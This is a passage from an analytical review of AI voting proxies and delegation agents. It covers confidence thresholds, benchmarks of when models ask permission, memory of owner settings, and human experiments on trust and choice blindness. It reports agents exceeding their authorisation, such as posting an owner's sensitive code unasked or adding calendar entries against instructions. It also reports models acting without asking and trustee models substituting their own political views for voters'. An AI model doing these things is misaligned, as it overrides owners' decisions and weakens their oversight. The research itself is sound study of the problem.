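$$U=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\delta^{t}u_t,$$

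and voted for the option with the higher total. Suppose the model expects Marta to score 40 in the first five years after a tax rise and 60 afterwards, and 55 throughout without it. With $\delta=0.5$ the totals are 98 for yes and 108 for no. With $\delta=0.9$ they are 261 and 258, and the vote flips. Nothing about Marta has changed, only the weight on her future, and somebody has to choose that weight.

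On subjects with broad expert agreement, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, long-term trustees generally voted more in line with the experts than delegates did. On contested subjects, they moved towards the position the model took when it wasn't asked to represent a voter. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% among delegates to 92% among trustees, and support for universal healthcare from about 65% to 99%. The shift was especially large for Republican and lower-income voters.

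The trustee's answers seem to depend more on which company made the model than on expertise. For the same 100 voters, support for considering race and gender in hiring and admissions fell from 57% to 26% with Claude Haiku but rose from 56% to 95% with GPT-4o mini. Support for higher tariffs, which most economists oppose, rose from 63% to 99% with Claude Sonnet but fell from 64% to 3% with GPT-4o mini. The voters were invented, so there was also no way to find out what would have served them.

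The loop of guess and correction also fails when the proxy is a trustee. A delegate's guess is wrong by definition if Marta says it is, but a trustee can reply that she is mistaken about her own interests. Her answers then no longer measure the trustee's errors, and her audits can't limit them.

The shareholder proposal offers a target in between, which is how the owner would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study the question. Giving some owners the time and material and then asking them would test this, at least in part. Until someone has done so, it is safer to treat the trustee's estimate as a reason to ask the owner. If the proxy predicts that Marta will vote no but estimates that a yes would leave her better off, it can show her both results and let her decide.

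## Benchmarks of when models ask and whether they learn an owner's settings

The rules for setting a threshold assume that the proxy asks whenever its confidence falls below a set number. In the AI agents that researchers tested in 2026, the language model usually decided for itself whether to ask, based on its instructions and any memory it had of the user. A model could predict Marta's votes with 86.5% accuracy and still cast most of the votes it was unsure about without asking her.

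### Judging an action and taking it

DelegationBench has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Pochampally ran ten models on every scenario five times.

Most scenarios come in matched pairs that differ in one feature. There are 48 pairs, 12 for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the user can undo it, and whether other people will see the result. One of the pairs about undoing an action uses the folder clean-up mentioned earlier. In the first version, the agent is about to move a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days. In the second, it is about to delete the same thumbnail permanently. A model that takes reversibility into account should act less often in the second version. If it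 acts in all five trials with the trash and in two of five with permanent deletion, its rate of acting falls 60 percentage points.

The benchmark uses pairs because agreement with human judgement alone is a poor test. Three computer science students labelled every scenario, and the models agreed with the majority label on 51% to 73% of them. Pochampally then wrote a crude rule that looked for risky words and phrases suggesting missing information. It agreed with the students 69% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs. Comparing the rule with the models isn't fair, because Pochampally had already seen the benchmark when writing it, but the result shows that a high agreement score is possible without responding to most of the differences between paired scenarios.

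The models reacted most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. For example, they mostly stopped moving a meeting when the user had asked only for a review of calendar conflicts. Across pairs of cases that differed in this way, each model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 points when the action was not requested. Making an action irreversible lowered the rate by 17 to 63 points, depending on the model, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students more than any other model did, but its rate of acting did not change on any of the 12 pairs that varied the stakes, so a proxy like it would in effect use the same threshold for acting on a neighbourhood survey and a thirty-year bond.

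Pochampally also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks in which the models had to decide what to do rather than judge a proposed action. They had simulated tools and could send the user a question at any point. Every model asked less often than it had when judging. The table gives the figures for the eight models with complete runs.

| Model | Asked when judging an action | Asked when carrying out the task |
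|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8% | 4.6% |

Of these eight models, the one that asked most often when judging hypothetical cases was also the one that asked least often when acting. An owner who chose her proxy by quizzing it about such cases could therefore end up with the model that consults her least.

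Some of the fall might be harmless, because a model that is free to choose its own action can put the thumbnail in the trash and then has nothing to ask about. This probably explains little of the fall, though, since two reviewers examined a sample of the models' calls to the tool in the original proposal and estimated that 94% to 96% of such calls did what the proposal would have done. Compared with the judging test, the tasks also hid the proposal, changed the reply format and left permission out of the prompt. Pochampally can't say which of these differences caused the fall.

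A fall this large would undo most of the benefit of Marta's threshold on her 200 questions. At a threshold of 0.95, the proxy should ask her about 100 of them, including 25 on which its guess is wrong. If it asked only a tenth of those 100, roughly the ratio for Flash-Lite, and chose them at random, it would make about 25 silent errors instead of 2. It would make 27 if it never asked, and six or seven with GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller fall.

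The wording of the question also affected how often models acted. Pochampally gave the models the same decisions in five formats, including a shorter version, one written like a policy, and one with the answer options in a different order. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting varied by as much as 52.5 points between formats, while Claude Opus 4.8's varied by no more than 4.2. With a model like GPT-OSS-20B, a provider could change how often every proxy consults its owner by rewording a prompt, even if no owner changed her settings.

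These figures come from a small test with synthetic scenarios. A review found that 13 of the 24 stakes and reversibility pairs changed something besides the intended feature. Without those pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's reaction to stakes shrank from 42 points to 12, and Claude Opus 4.8's grew from 65 to 100. The labels came from only three students, who were unrepresentative and all agreed on only 79 of the 156 scenarios. They were also more willing than the models to take actions the user had not requested, and in 8 of those 12 scenarios the majority would still have acted. I wouldn't read much into a model's exact score against such labels, but the students' disagreement suggests that no single default would suit every owner.

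### Overstepping what the owner allowed

Models that decide against unrequested actions when judging them still take such actions during real tasks. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the owner's instruction, what counts as finishing it, and one or more actions she did not authorise. In one, the owner asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the correct fix but also posts a reply containing sensitive code from the owner's account.

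They tested four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high), and the rate was also 19.1% among runs where the agent completed the task. On DelegationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol's and Claude Sonnet 5's rates of acting had dropped by 92 and 85 points when the user hadn't requested the action, but here the two models overstepped in 15% and 18% of runs. The tasks differ, so the results don't measure the same thing, but they fit the pattern of models being more careful as judges than as agents.

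On 87 pairs of otherwise matching tasks, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures (23.5% of runs) than under malicious instructions planted in the material (17.6%). The everyday pressures included vague instructions, a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden one, and people without authority who made the forbidden action sound reasonable. An example of the last would be a friendly campaign volunteer who writes to Marta's proxy that Marta would surely want her name on the public letter.

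Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the owner before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. After adjusting for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower in runs where the agent asked a question. This does not establish that asking prevented the oversteps. Agents may ask more on tasks where the boundary is easier to see, and an agent that happens to be cautious in a given run may both ask more and overstep less.

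The timing of the questions further complicates the comparison. Of the 313 overstepping runs that contained a question, 214 contained one only after the first overstep, too late to prevent it. If those runs are counted as lacking a timely question, the overstepping rates become about 5% for runs with a timely question and 25% for runs without one. That contrast is too favourable to asking, because an agent that oversteps at once has no time to ask first, while one that never oversteps has the whole run. A fair test would assign some agents at random to ask before acting, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

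They also ran 30 tasks three times with each combination. In 24.3% of cases, at least one of the three runs included an overstep. If oversteps happened at random at roughly the overall rate, the figure would be about 47%. So an agent tends to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks, and an owner who finds one silent error has good reason to check similar decisions first.

The method probably undercounts how often agents exceed their authority, because it detects only the actions that the researchers had listed in advance for each task. An agent could overstep in some other way and still pass. A language model checked for the listed actions, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 runs.

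### When a preference is in doubt

A voting proxy more often has to ask because it is unsure what the owner wants. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in which a user's earlier preference still held, had become doubtful, or had changed. For example, someone says she likes savoury food and later mentions exploring the local bakeries. An assistant could recommend something savoury anyway, ask an open question, check whether she still prefers savoury food, or offer both savoury and sweet options.

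Annotators first chose the replies they preferred in 500 dialogues in five languages, with three annotators for each. They chose the reply that simply acted on the user's preference 90% of the time when that preference was settled, but only 8.5% of the time when it was doubtful. In the doubtful cases, most of their other choices split almost evenly between checking the old preference (28.4%), asking an open question (27.0%) and offering options (26.6%). The first two correspond to check-backs with and without the guess shown, and annotators didn't clearly favour either.

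Dey and colleagues then tested eight models. Given four candidate replies to a doubtful case, two of them suitable, the models picked a suitable one 82.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. When they wrote their own reply, its main approach was suitable only 36.9% of the time, though the best model, GPT-5.4, reached 62%. In 59% of the replies, the models mostly just acted on the old preference. As DelegationBench also found with permissions, models are better at recognising when to ask than at asking.

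These results cover chat replies rather than actions, a panel of language models classified the replies, and newer models have since come out. When the researchers told a model which approach to take, it did so on 95% of turns. Explaining all the approaches and when to use each did not consistently help, and neither did supplying the user's preference history. So the models could check back when told to, but were bad at deciding when to do it. Training aimed specifically at that decision helped somewhat.

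### Settings learned from corrections

A proxy could also use corrections to learn when its owner wants to be asked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents learn this kind of setting over months of use. Its benchmark, MemPABench, has 14 settings, including how much the agent does on its own, whether it contacts the user unprompted, and how it asks for missing information. Each setting has one value for work and one for personal life, so each user has 28 values.

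Language models played four users based on characters from two American sitcoms, with names and places changed so that an agent could not rely on knowing the shows. Each user went through 99 sessions covering four months. In 94 sessions, the agent carried out live tasks, and the user reacted to its behaviour without naming the preferred setting. In the other five, a scripted mishap led the user to change one setting. Afterwards, the agent faced tasks that required it to choose a value for each of the 28 settings.

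Li and colleagues compared four memory systems, each with four models. Three (simple retrieval, Mem0 and MemOS) store records of past sessions and search them for entries that resemble the user's new message. The fourth keeps a summary in a file, which the agent reads in full every time. They also tested agents with no memory and agents that received the correct setting directly. Random choice would be right 45.2% of the time.

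| What the agent had | Right setting | Right for both work and personal life, where they differ | Right before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Simple retrieval | 49.9% | 20.8% | 15.0% |
| Mem0 | 50.0% | 22.2% | 14.2% |
| MemOS | 50.0% | 19.9% | 10.8% |
| Memory file | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| The setting itself | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

After four months of feedback, agents with the retrieval systems did no better than agents with no memory. The memory file improved accuracy by 9.6 points, about a fifth of the gap between agents with no memory and agents that were given the setting.

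Retrieval failed because the search returned the wrong part of the history. One user had objected to an unprompted reminder from the agent, and all three retrieval systems had stored the objection. When a similar situation came up, simple retrieval returned the old reminder without the objection, the other two returned unrelated events, and the agent again contacted the user unprompted. In a sample of the final tests, the retrieved text included a relevant preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the memory file.

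This is a natural weakness of searching for similar text. Suppose Marta tells her proxy, during a discussion of the library measure, to ask her about anything that raises taxes. Months later a school bond comes up. The search is likely to find her opinions on schools but miss her instruction, because she gave it in a conversation about libraries.

The memory file also led agents to apply preferences where they didn't belong. One user told the agent in a personal session to handle one task at a time. The file recorded this as a general rule, and with three of the four models the agent then followed it at work too, where the user wanted several topics organised together. When a setting differed between work and personal life, agents with the file applied the value for one to the other in 27% of cases. They got both values right less often than agents with no memory. A voting proxy could make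 the same mistake if Marta was relaxed about city measures and strict about state ones.

The settings that matter most to a check-back design were among the hardest to learn. Agents chose the right value for how to ask for information and handle several topics 34% to 44% of the time, depending on the memory system, compared with 57% to 69% for tone and style of expression.

### Rules that the owner writes down

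Agents did far better when told what to do. In MemPABench, models scored at most 59% without the owner's setting and 99% on the same tests once they received it. Pochampally found something similar with permissions, testing three models on 96 cases in which a written policy determined the right decision. For instance, a calendar policy might let the agent move a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected time slot. These two conditions produce four cases, and the agent may act alone in only one of them.

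The models' balanced accuracy on these cases, the average of their accuracy where they should act and where they should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. They never took an action that the policy reserved for the user. Apart from a few malformed replies, their only mistakes were six unnecessary questions. In a separate study, models from five families had to follow a standing policy, and they acted without the required approval in 2 of 600 cases. When the user said no, they never went ahead in 268 attempts. When an agent had asked a simple permission question and the user replied "Yes, go ahead with that action", it carried on 97.5% of the time. It did so less often when its question had also involved timing, alternatives or missing facts.

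The policy cases were clearer than the ambiguous ones, so their high scores do not prove that a written rule would have fixed the mistakes in the ambiguous cases. The MemPABench comparison is stronger evidence because it varied only the agent's information about the setting. Together, the results favour letting Marta state her threshold over having the proxy work it out from her reactions.

However, agents that choose the right setting do not always follow it. Li and colleagues found that the agents' behaviour was satisfactory in 95% of cases for 25 of the 30 settings they examined, but in only 60% for the other five. Two of those five concerned how to ask for information, and there the agents mostly asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions.

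It also matters whether a rule refers to the action or to the model's confidence. A model can tell from the action itself whether "Ask before you delete anything permanently" applies, but to follow "Ask when you are less than 85% sure" it has to notice its own doubt at the right moment, which the models in Dey and colleagues' study did poorly. None of these benchmarks tested a numerical confidence threshold.

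A proxy's designers can avoid much of this problem by not leaving the model to decide whether to ask. The model supplies a guess and a confidence figure, and if the figure is below Marta's threshold, an ordinary program blocks the vote until she answers. MemPABench already works partly like this, with separate software holding back an action once the agent has chosen to wait for approval. Any decision made below the threshold without asking Marta would also show up as a fault in the program's log. However, the program can't correct a confidence figure that is too high, and if Marta has a stricter threshold for taxes, something still has to identify which measures are about taxes.

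Corrections remain useful under this arrangement because Marta won't foresee every rule she needs. After she has overruled the proxy on three tax votes, it could ask, "Should I check with you on all tax measures, or only on city ones?" Her answer becomes a written rule with a stated scope, which she can see and change. She has to answer only one question, and the rule avoids both failures in MemPABench because the model can be given a short list of rules every time, and each rule names the context where it applies.

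### What simulated owners leave out

The owners in these benchmarks were far easier to work with than real ones. Zhang and colleagues' simulated owner always answered, knew exactly where the boundary lay, and was instructed to refuse every unauthorised action the agent proposed. In the notation used earlier, its $q$ was close to 1, so the benchmark can't show how well asking protects an owner who lets some bad proposals through. The simulated owner also didn't get tired, so its answers would have been no worse after twenty questions.

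MemPABench's users remembered past annoyances and could become more insistent, but their reactions were unusually clear. Human annotators checked a sample of sessions and confirmed that 99.3% of the users' reactions conveyed the intended preference. Real complaints are vaguer. "Why did you send that?" might mean that the timing was bad, that the message was wrong, or that the agent should have asked. Agents that gained only ten points from clear reactions would probably learn less from vague ones.

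Four characters from two sitcoms cover little of the range of real people. These tests also have a correct answer, because the researchers fixed each user's settings in advance. Marta, however, may not know how many questions she can stand until she has had a month of them, or how much a wrong vote bothers her until the proxy has cast one.

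## Experiments on how people check, correct and trust a proxy

The simulated owners in the benchmarks knew what they wanted. Real people sometimes approve a proxy's wrong guess, and some then defend it as if it had been their own view. A proxy that stores every approval as a fact about its owner will learn these errors too.

### How much a yes proves

Suppose the proxy shows Marta a guess that it holds with confidence $p$. As before, she catches a share $q$ of wrong guesses and overturns a share $r$ of right ones. If she says yes, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the guess is right:

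$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

If a proxy is 60% confident in a guess and its owner never overturns a right guess but catches every wrong one, a guess she approves is certain to be right. If she catches only half of the wrong guesses, her approval raises the probability that the guess is right from 60% to only 75%. If she catches 22% of them, the probability rises to 66%.

The 22% comes from research on "choice blindness", people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes an early experiment from 2005, in which Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes gave them the face they had not chosen, and people explained why they had chosen it.

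Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions, including positions on current public controversies. Their paper survey used a magic trick to reverse some of the participants' answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one of two. Many of them argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

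The other 31% caught both reversals. Participants caught fewer than half of the reversals overall, so if everyone were equally attentive and caught each reversal independently, fewer than 25% would have caught both. Either some people check much more carefully than others, or catching one reversal makes people more alert to the next. In the first case, $q$ differs between owners, so a provider can't use one figure for all of them.

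In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) studied voters during a close general election in Sweden. They asked people how they intended to vote and surveyed them on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. By sleight of hand, they then changed the answers to fit the opposite camp and asked participants to explain them. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changed answers. At that detection rate, it would no longer be worth interrupting Marta to ask about the guesses in her middle group, which were made at 85% confidence.

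The effect of false feedback on votes is less certain than people's failure to notice it. The Swedish participants' voting intentions shifted after they saw their altered survey scores, but Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no shift in Argentina. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves, at least momentarily, as more open to rival candidates, and that Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible.

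The Argentine participants were also less confident in the altered answers than in the unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. A proxy could therefore ask Marta how sure she is and treat a hesitant yes as weaker evidence. The difference in confidence is an average over many people, though, and may be too small to identify a particular mistaken yes.

These experiments are harsher than an ordinary check-back because the researchers told people that the altered answer was their own. When a proxy tells Marta "You would probably vote yes", it is openly making a prediction, which she has less reason to accept. The experiments more closely resemble a proxy misquoting her, such as by saying "You told me in March that you oppose school bonds" when she hadn't. This is a realistic risk, given how badly the memory systems in MemPABench handled preferences.

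*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a better estimate of how well people judge approvals when no trick is involved. Participants from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and seven were unrequested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They stopped 60% of the unrequested actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

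If we treat unrequested actions as wrong guesses, $q$ is 0.6 and $r$ is 0.06, which would lower Marta's threshold from 0.95 to about 0.83. If the proxy were 60% confident in a guess, her yes would then raise the probability that it is right to 78%, and her no would lower it to 13%, so the proxy would learn more from her corrections than from her confirmations. But some participants may have wanted the extra actions. Thirty of the 34 allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group stopped 68% of the unrequested actions.

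### Showing the guess or asking first

An AI suggestion can also shift people's opinions when nobody tells them that the suggested view was their own. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side leaned towards that side in their posts and in a survey afterwards. An assistant that suggests text throughout a post probably has more influence than a one-line guess, but a voting proxy would show its owner guesses for years.

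The proxy can avoid this influence by asking Marta first and revealing its guess afterwards, the order Chan and colleagues used to test their twins. The guess then can't affect her answer, and she still finds out whether the proxy was right. If they disagree, she may reconsider and change her vote. The proxy should then cast the vote using her final answer but score its guess against her first, because scoring against the final answer would count a guess as correct whenever it had persuaded her.

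Marta has to do more work when the proxy asks for her answer before showing its guess. The proxy can test whether the extra work is worthwhile by choosing the order at random. Suppose she agrees with 75% of its guesses when she answers first and 90% when she sees the guess first. Because the order is random, the two sets of questions are equally hard on average, so the 15-point difference is the effect of showing the guess. If her first answers are correct and she never rejects a right guess, she approves 15 of every 25 wrong guesses and catches the other 10, so $q$ is 0.4.

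One owner's answers give only a rough estimate. With 50 questions in each order, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to 30 points. A provider could pool results from many owners, but the average would hide the differences in attention suggested by the Swedish survey. For an important vote, it makes sense to ask first without waiting for the estimate.

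### Whether a proxy weakens the views it reports

Marta may have had no view on the library measure for the proxy to guess until it asked her. Perhaps she decided that the money should come from the existing budget only because she had to answer. If people form political preferences partly by making decisions, a proxy that decides for Marta takes away her chances to form them. Over the years, it would have fewer real opinions to predict and would increasingly base its guesses on old ones.

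Some evidence suggests that choices shape preferences as well as follow from them. *Manipulation Detection* cites studies in which people came to like options more after choosing them and less after rejecting them, although other researchers have disputed this. *Depolarizing American voters* proposes that people treat their own survey answers as behaviour and infer their reasons from those answers.

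The same could happen with a proxy's voting record. Marta might see that her proxy has voted against five tax rises in her name and conclude that she opposes tax rises. The proxy's next guess would then be right because its earlier votes helped to form her opinion. An audit would not detect this, because it compares the proxy's vote with the opinion she holds now. A proxy can therefore have a low silent error rate even though it has changed its owner's opinions.

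A defender of the design can reply that check-backs keep the owner engaged. The proxy handles the questions on which her view is obvious and brings her the others, where her thinking is likely to matter most. Without a proxy, she might think about even fewer questions, since many people skip minor ballot measures. Someone who would have skipped all twenty would think about the six that the proxy brings her.

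The experiments support this reply only in part. Participants in the choice-blindness studies engaged with the questions and gave good arguments for positions they had rejected minutes before. So people can think about a guess and still not notice that it is wrong. In Yan's study, the people who had to approve every action spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. That leaves little time to form a view, though these were simulated errands and people might spend longer on a tax measure.

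Open questions fit the reply better, because Marta can't answer them just by agreeing. But the proxy still asks them only when it is unsure. With a threshold of 0.85, she answers 40 of her 200 questions, and she will answer fewer if the proxy gets better at predicting her. An owner who wants to stay in practice could require a minimum number of open questions each year, however confident the proxy is. Under the cost rule, some of these would waste the owner's time, because the only benefit the rule counts is preventing errors.

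The long-term effect is harder to establish. The experiments that measured shifts in opinion did so shortly after the manipulation, while the objection is about what happens to citizens over several elections. To test it, researchers would need to give proxies to randomly chosen voters and, years later, compare what voters with and without proxies know and think about politics.

### Trust after an error

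The owner's trust in the proxy determines how much she lets it decide. To study how trust changes, in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) had 30 students and professionals read logs of an AI agent's week with a user and rate their trust on a five-point scale at days 2, 4 and 7. In one log, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get her confirmation before it adds review sessions to her calendar. The agent asks on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session in a free slot without asking and then tells her.

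Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent went from respecting the user's wishes to overstepping them, even though nothing went wrong with the session itself. Trust rose by 1.27 points when the agent returned to respecting them. When the agent overstepped once between two acceptable actions, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the last action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness.

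Some lasting loss of trust is reasonable. An owner who updates by Bayes' rule from a uniform prior would put the agent's reliability at 67% after one good action, and at 60% after a good, a bad and a good one. That is a fall of seven percentage points, while the participants' trust fell by a quarter of their scale's range. The comparison is loose because a trust rating isn't a probability, but the participants seem to have treated the overstep as worse than one failure in three attempts.

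Under Bayes' rule, an early error should also reduce trust more than a late one, but Oh and colleagues' three checkpoints are too few to test this. They cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms a human forecaster. If Marta reacts that way, a long record of good votes may protect her trust in the proxy less than Bayes' rule implies.

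*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied 20 computer science students who used an agent themselves, whereas participants in Oh and colleagues' study only read about someone else's. Each student gave the agent, OpenClaw, five tasks that used synthetic documents and a test email account, and rated it on five-point scales after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
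|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 participants named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the email task, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent acted without asking.

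The regret also appeared in the planning task, where several students were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file without telling them. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that trust was low and the wish for approval high in the email task because the action was irreversible and visible to other people. They base this on the file check, which was also high-stakes but produced neither reaction. They acknowledge that their evidence can't isolate those causes. In the file check, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. Students also rated success lowest on the email task, so part of their lower trust may reflect the quality of the work.

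In both studies, people objected when an agent acted without asking, even when they had little complaint about the result. Marta might therefore forgive a wrong guess in a check-back more easily than a correct vote on a subject she had reserved for herself. If so, the proxy can show her its mistakes without losing too much of her trust.

### Updates that bring new errors

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that a more accurate model can reduce a team's performance if its human member has learned the old model's errors. The person keeps trusting the new model where the old one was reliable and checking it where the old one was weak. A proxy's owner can be worse off with a better model for the same reason.

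Suppose Marta's proxy is right on 49 of 50 library votes and 41 of 50 tax votes. Having learned this, she lets it decide library votes alone and has it ask her about taxes, so it makes one silent error. The provider then installs a new model that is right on 45 of the library votes and 49 of the tax votes, which raises overall accuracy from 90% to 94%. If Marta doesn't change her settings, her silent errors rise from one to five, and she still answers 50 tax questions, 49 of which the new model would have got right.

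Bansal and colleagues measured this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C=\frac{\text{cases both models get right}}{\text{cases the old model got right}}.$$

They proposed training each update with an extra penalty for errors that the old model did not make, which may reduce accuracy somewhat. A proxy's provider could also tell Marta which subjects have changed and audit more silent decisions for a while after each update. Her earlier audits covered the old model, so she can't rely on them to judge the new one.

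### How much owners differ in tolerance

People disagree about how often software should interrupt them. *Polite Personal Agents* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2006) surveyed 42 people who had used software assistants. Ten per cent didn't mind interruptions, 14% would never accept them, and 76% accepted them if the reason was important and relevant to them. In the screening survey for *Assistant or Actor?*, 42% of 64 students were comfortable sharing control with an AI system, and 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help. Only 6% wanted to delegate fully, and only 5% wanted to do everything themselves.

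Most people thus want something between the extremes, and what they want depends on the situation. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people to imagine a future personal assistant and decide what data it could share with which apps. They could choose to always share, share but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or always refuse. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which reuses the answers of 203 American participants, describes them as varying widely from person to person. The same person would also share her location with one app and refuse it to another.

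Schiaffino and Amandi built their agent around this variation. It recorded each situation in which it had offered help with a calendar, what it did, whether it interrupted, and how the user reacted. It then looked for patterns. For example, a user might ask to be interrupted next time whenever the agent had only left a notice about a conflicting meeting. The agent gave each resulting rule a certainty score, weighting the pattern's frequency at 0.7 and the evidence for and against it at 0.15 each. A pattern found in 60% of the records, with nothing against it, scored $0.7\times0.6+0.15=0.57$. The agent used rules that scored above 0.2.

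One experiment compared a context-aware agent with one that followed Maes's approach and chose its action by confidence alone. Across 39 sets of calendar records, the context-aware agent picked the right kind of help 70% of the time and the confidence-based agent 60%. The difference was clearest when a problem was common and the user wanted only a warning. In those cases the confidence-based agent had a high confidence score for its solution, so it proposed the solution or carried it out.

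The test was small and favoured stated preferences, because Schiaffino and Amandi built the records from interviews with 12 users about what they wanted. But it shows a limit of any single confidence threshold. Marta's proxy may predict her vote on a school bond with 97% confidence, but that figure doesn't show whether she wants it to vote, ask her or just remind her of the date.

Whether the use of an AI assistant varies more from person to person or from task to task depends on the experiment. In *Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026), 73 students completed 16 tasks in a web application for managing posts and users, and 50 of them could also hand tasks to an AI assistant. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used it, and the type of task made no significant difference. Students sent the assistant an average of 0.39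 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per update task, so they didn't avoid it for the more destructive action. Half of the 50 were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible, but some of them hardly used it.

The students in *Assistant or Actor?* distinguished sharply between sending an email and the other tasks. This need not conflict with Dizon and colleagues' finding. They counted messages, and message counts don't measure how carefully someone phrased a request or checked the result. Deleting a post in an experimental system also has no social consequences, whereas Pochampally and colleagues asked people what they wanted just after an agent had sent an email in their name. For a voting proxy, the results suggest that owners need different starting thresholds and that each owner will also want exceptions for particular kinds of action.

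### What owners say they want and what they approve

Yan's study tested whether people's own rules protect them better than case-by-case approval. In one group, 34 people had to approve each action. Another 44 had a model that let some actions through and passed the rest to them. Another 35 wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

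| Design | Questions per person | Unrequested actions stopped | Seconds spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 |

The participants who set their own rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but when the assistant asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. Participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules.

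That 67% leaves out people who had banned an action, since the assistant never asked them about it. When they are included, the assistant still read private messages for more of the people with rules (19 of 35, or 54%) than of those who approved every action (12 of 34, or 35%). Yan also extended recruitment for the rules group alone, so assignment to it was not fully random. The difference between the rules group and the model-review group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants may have felt that writing the rules had already protected them, but Yan did not test this.

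"Ask me" is therefore a poor measure of an owner's tolerance for errors, because choosing it shows only that she wants to decide later. Before the task, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle examples of each kind of action. About a quarter of the outcomes in the first two groups didn't match those preferences, and the group with its own rules did no better. Participants still reported feeling in control under all three designs, so Marta's satisfaction with her settings would not show that the settings work.

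Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Janus*, compared six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways, using three scenarios and three synthetic responders (programs that take the user's place). User input considerably improved privacy and security, and AI help with decisions could reduce mental effort, but no assistant was best in every context. According to Yan, one assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule that sometimes didn't fit later cases.

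Synthetic responders let researchers test many designs cheaply, including how well each works when a user is tired of giving permission, but they can't show how quickly real people tire. Language models also aren't good judges of trust. When Oh and colleagues had them rate it, their scores mostly followed the quality of the work and depended much less than people's did on whether the agent had respected the user's wishes.

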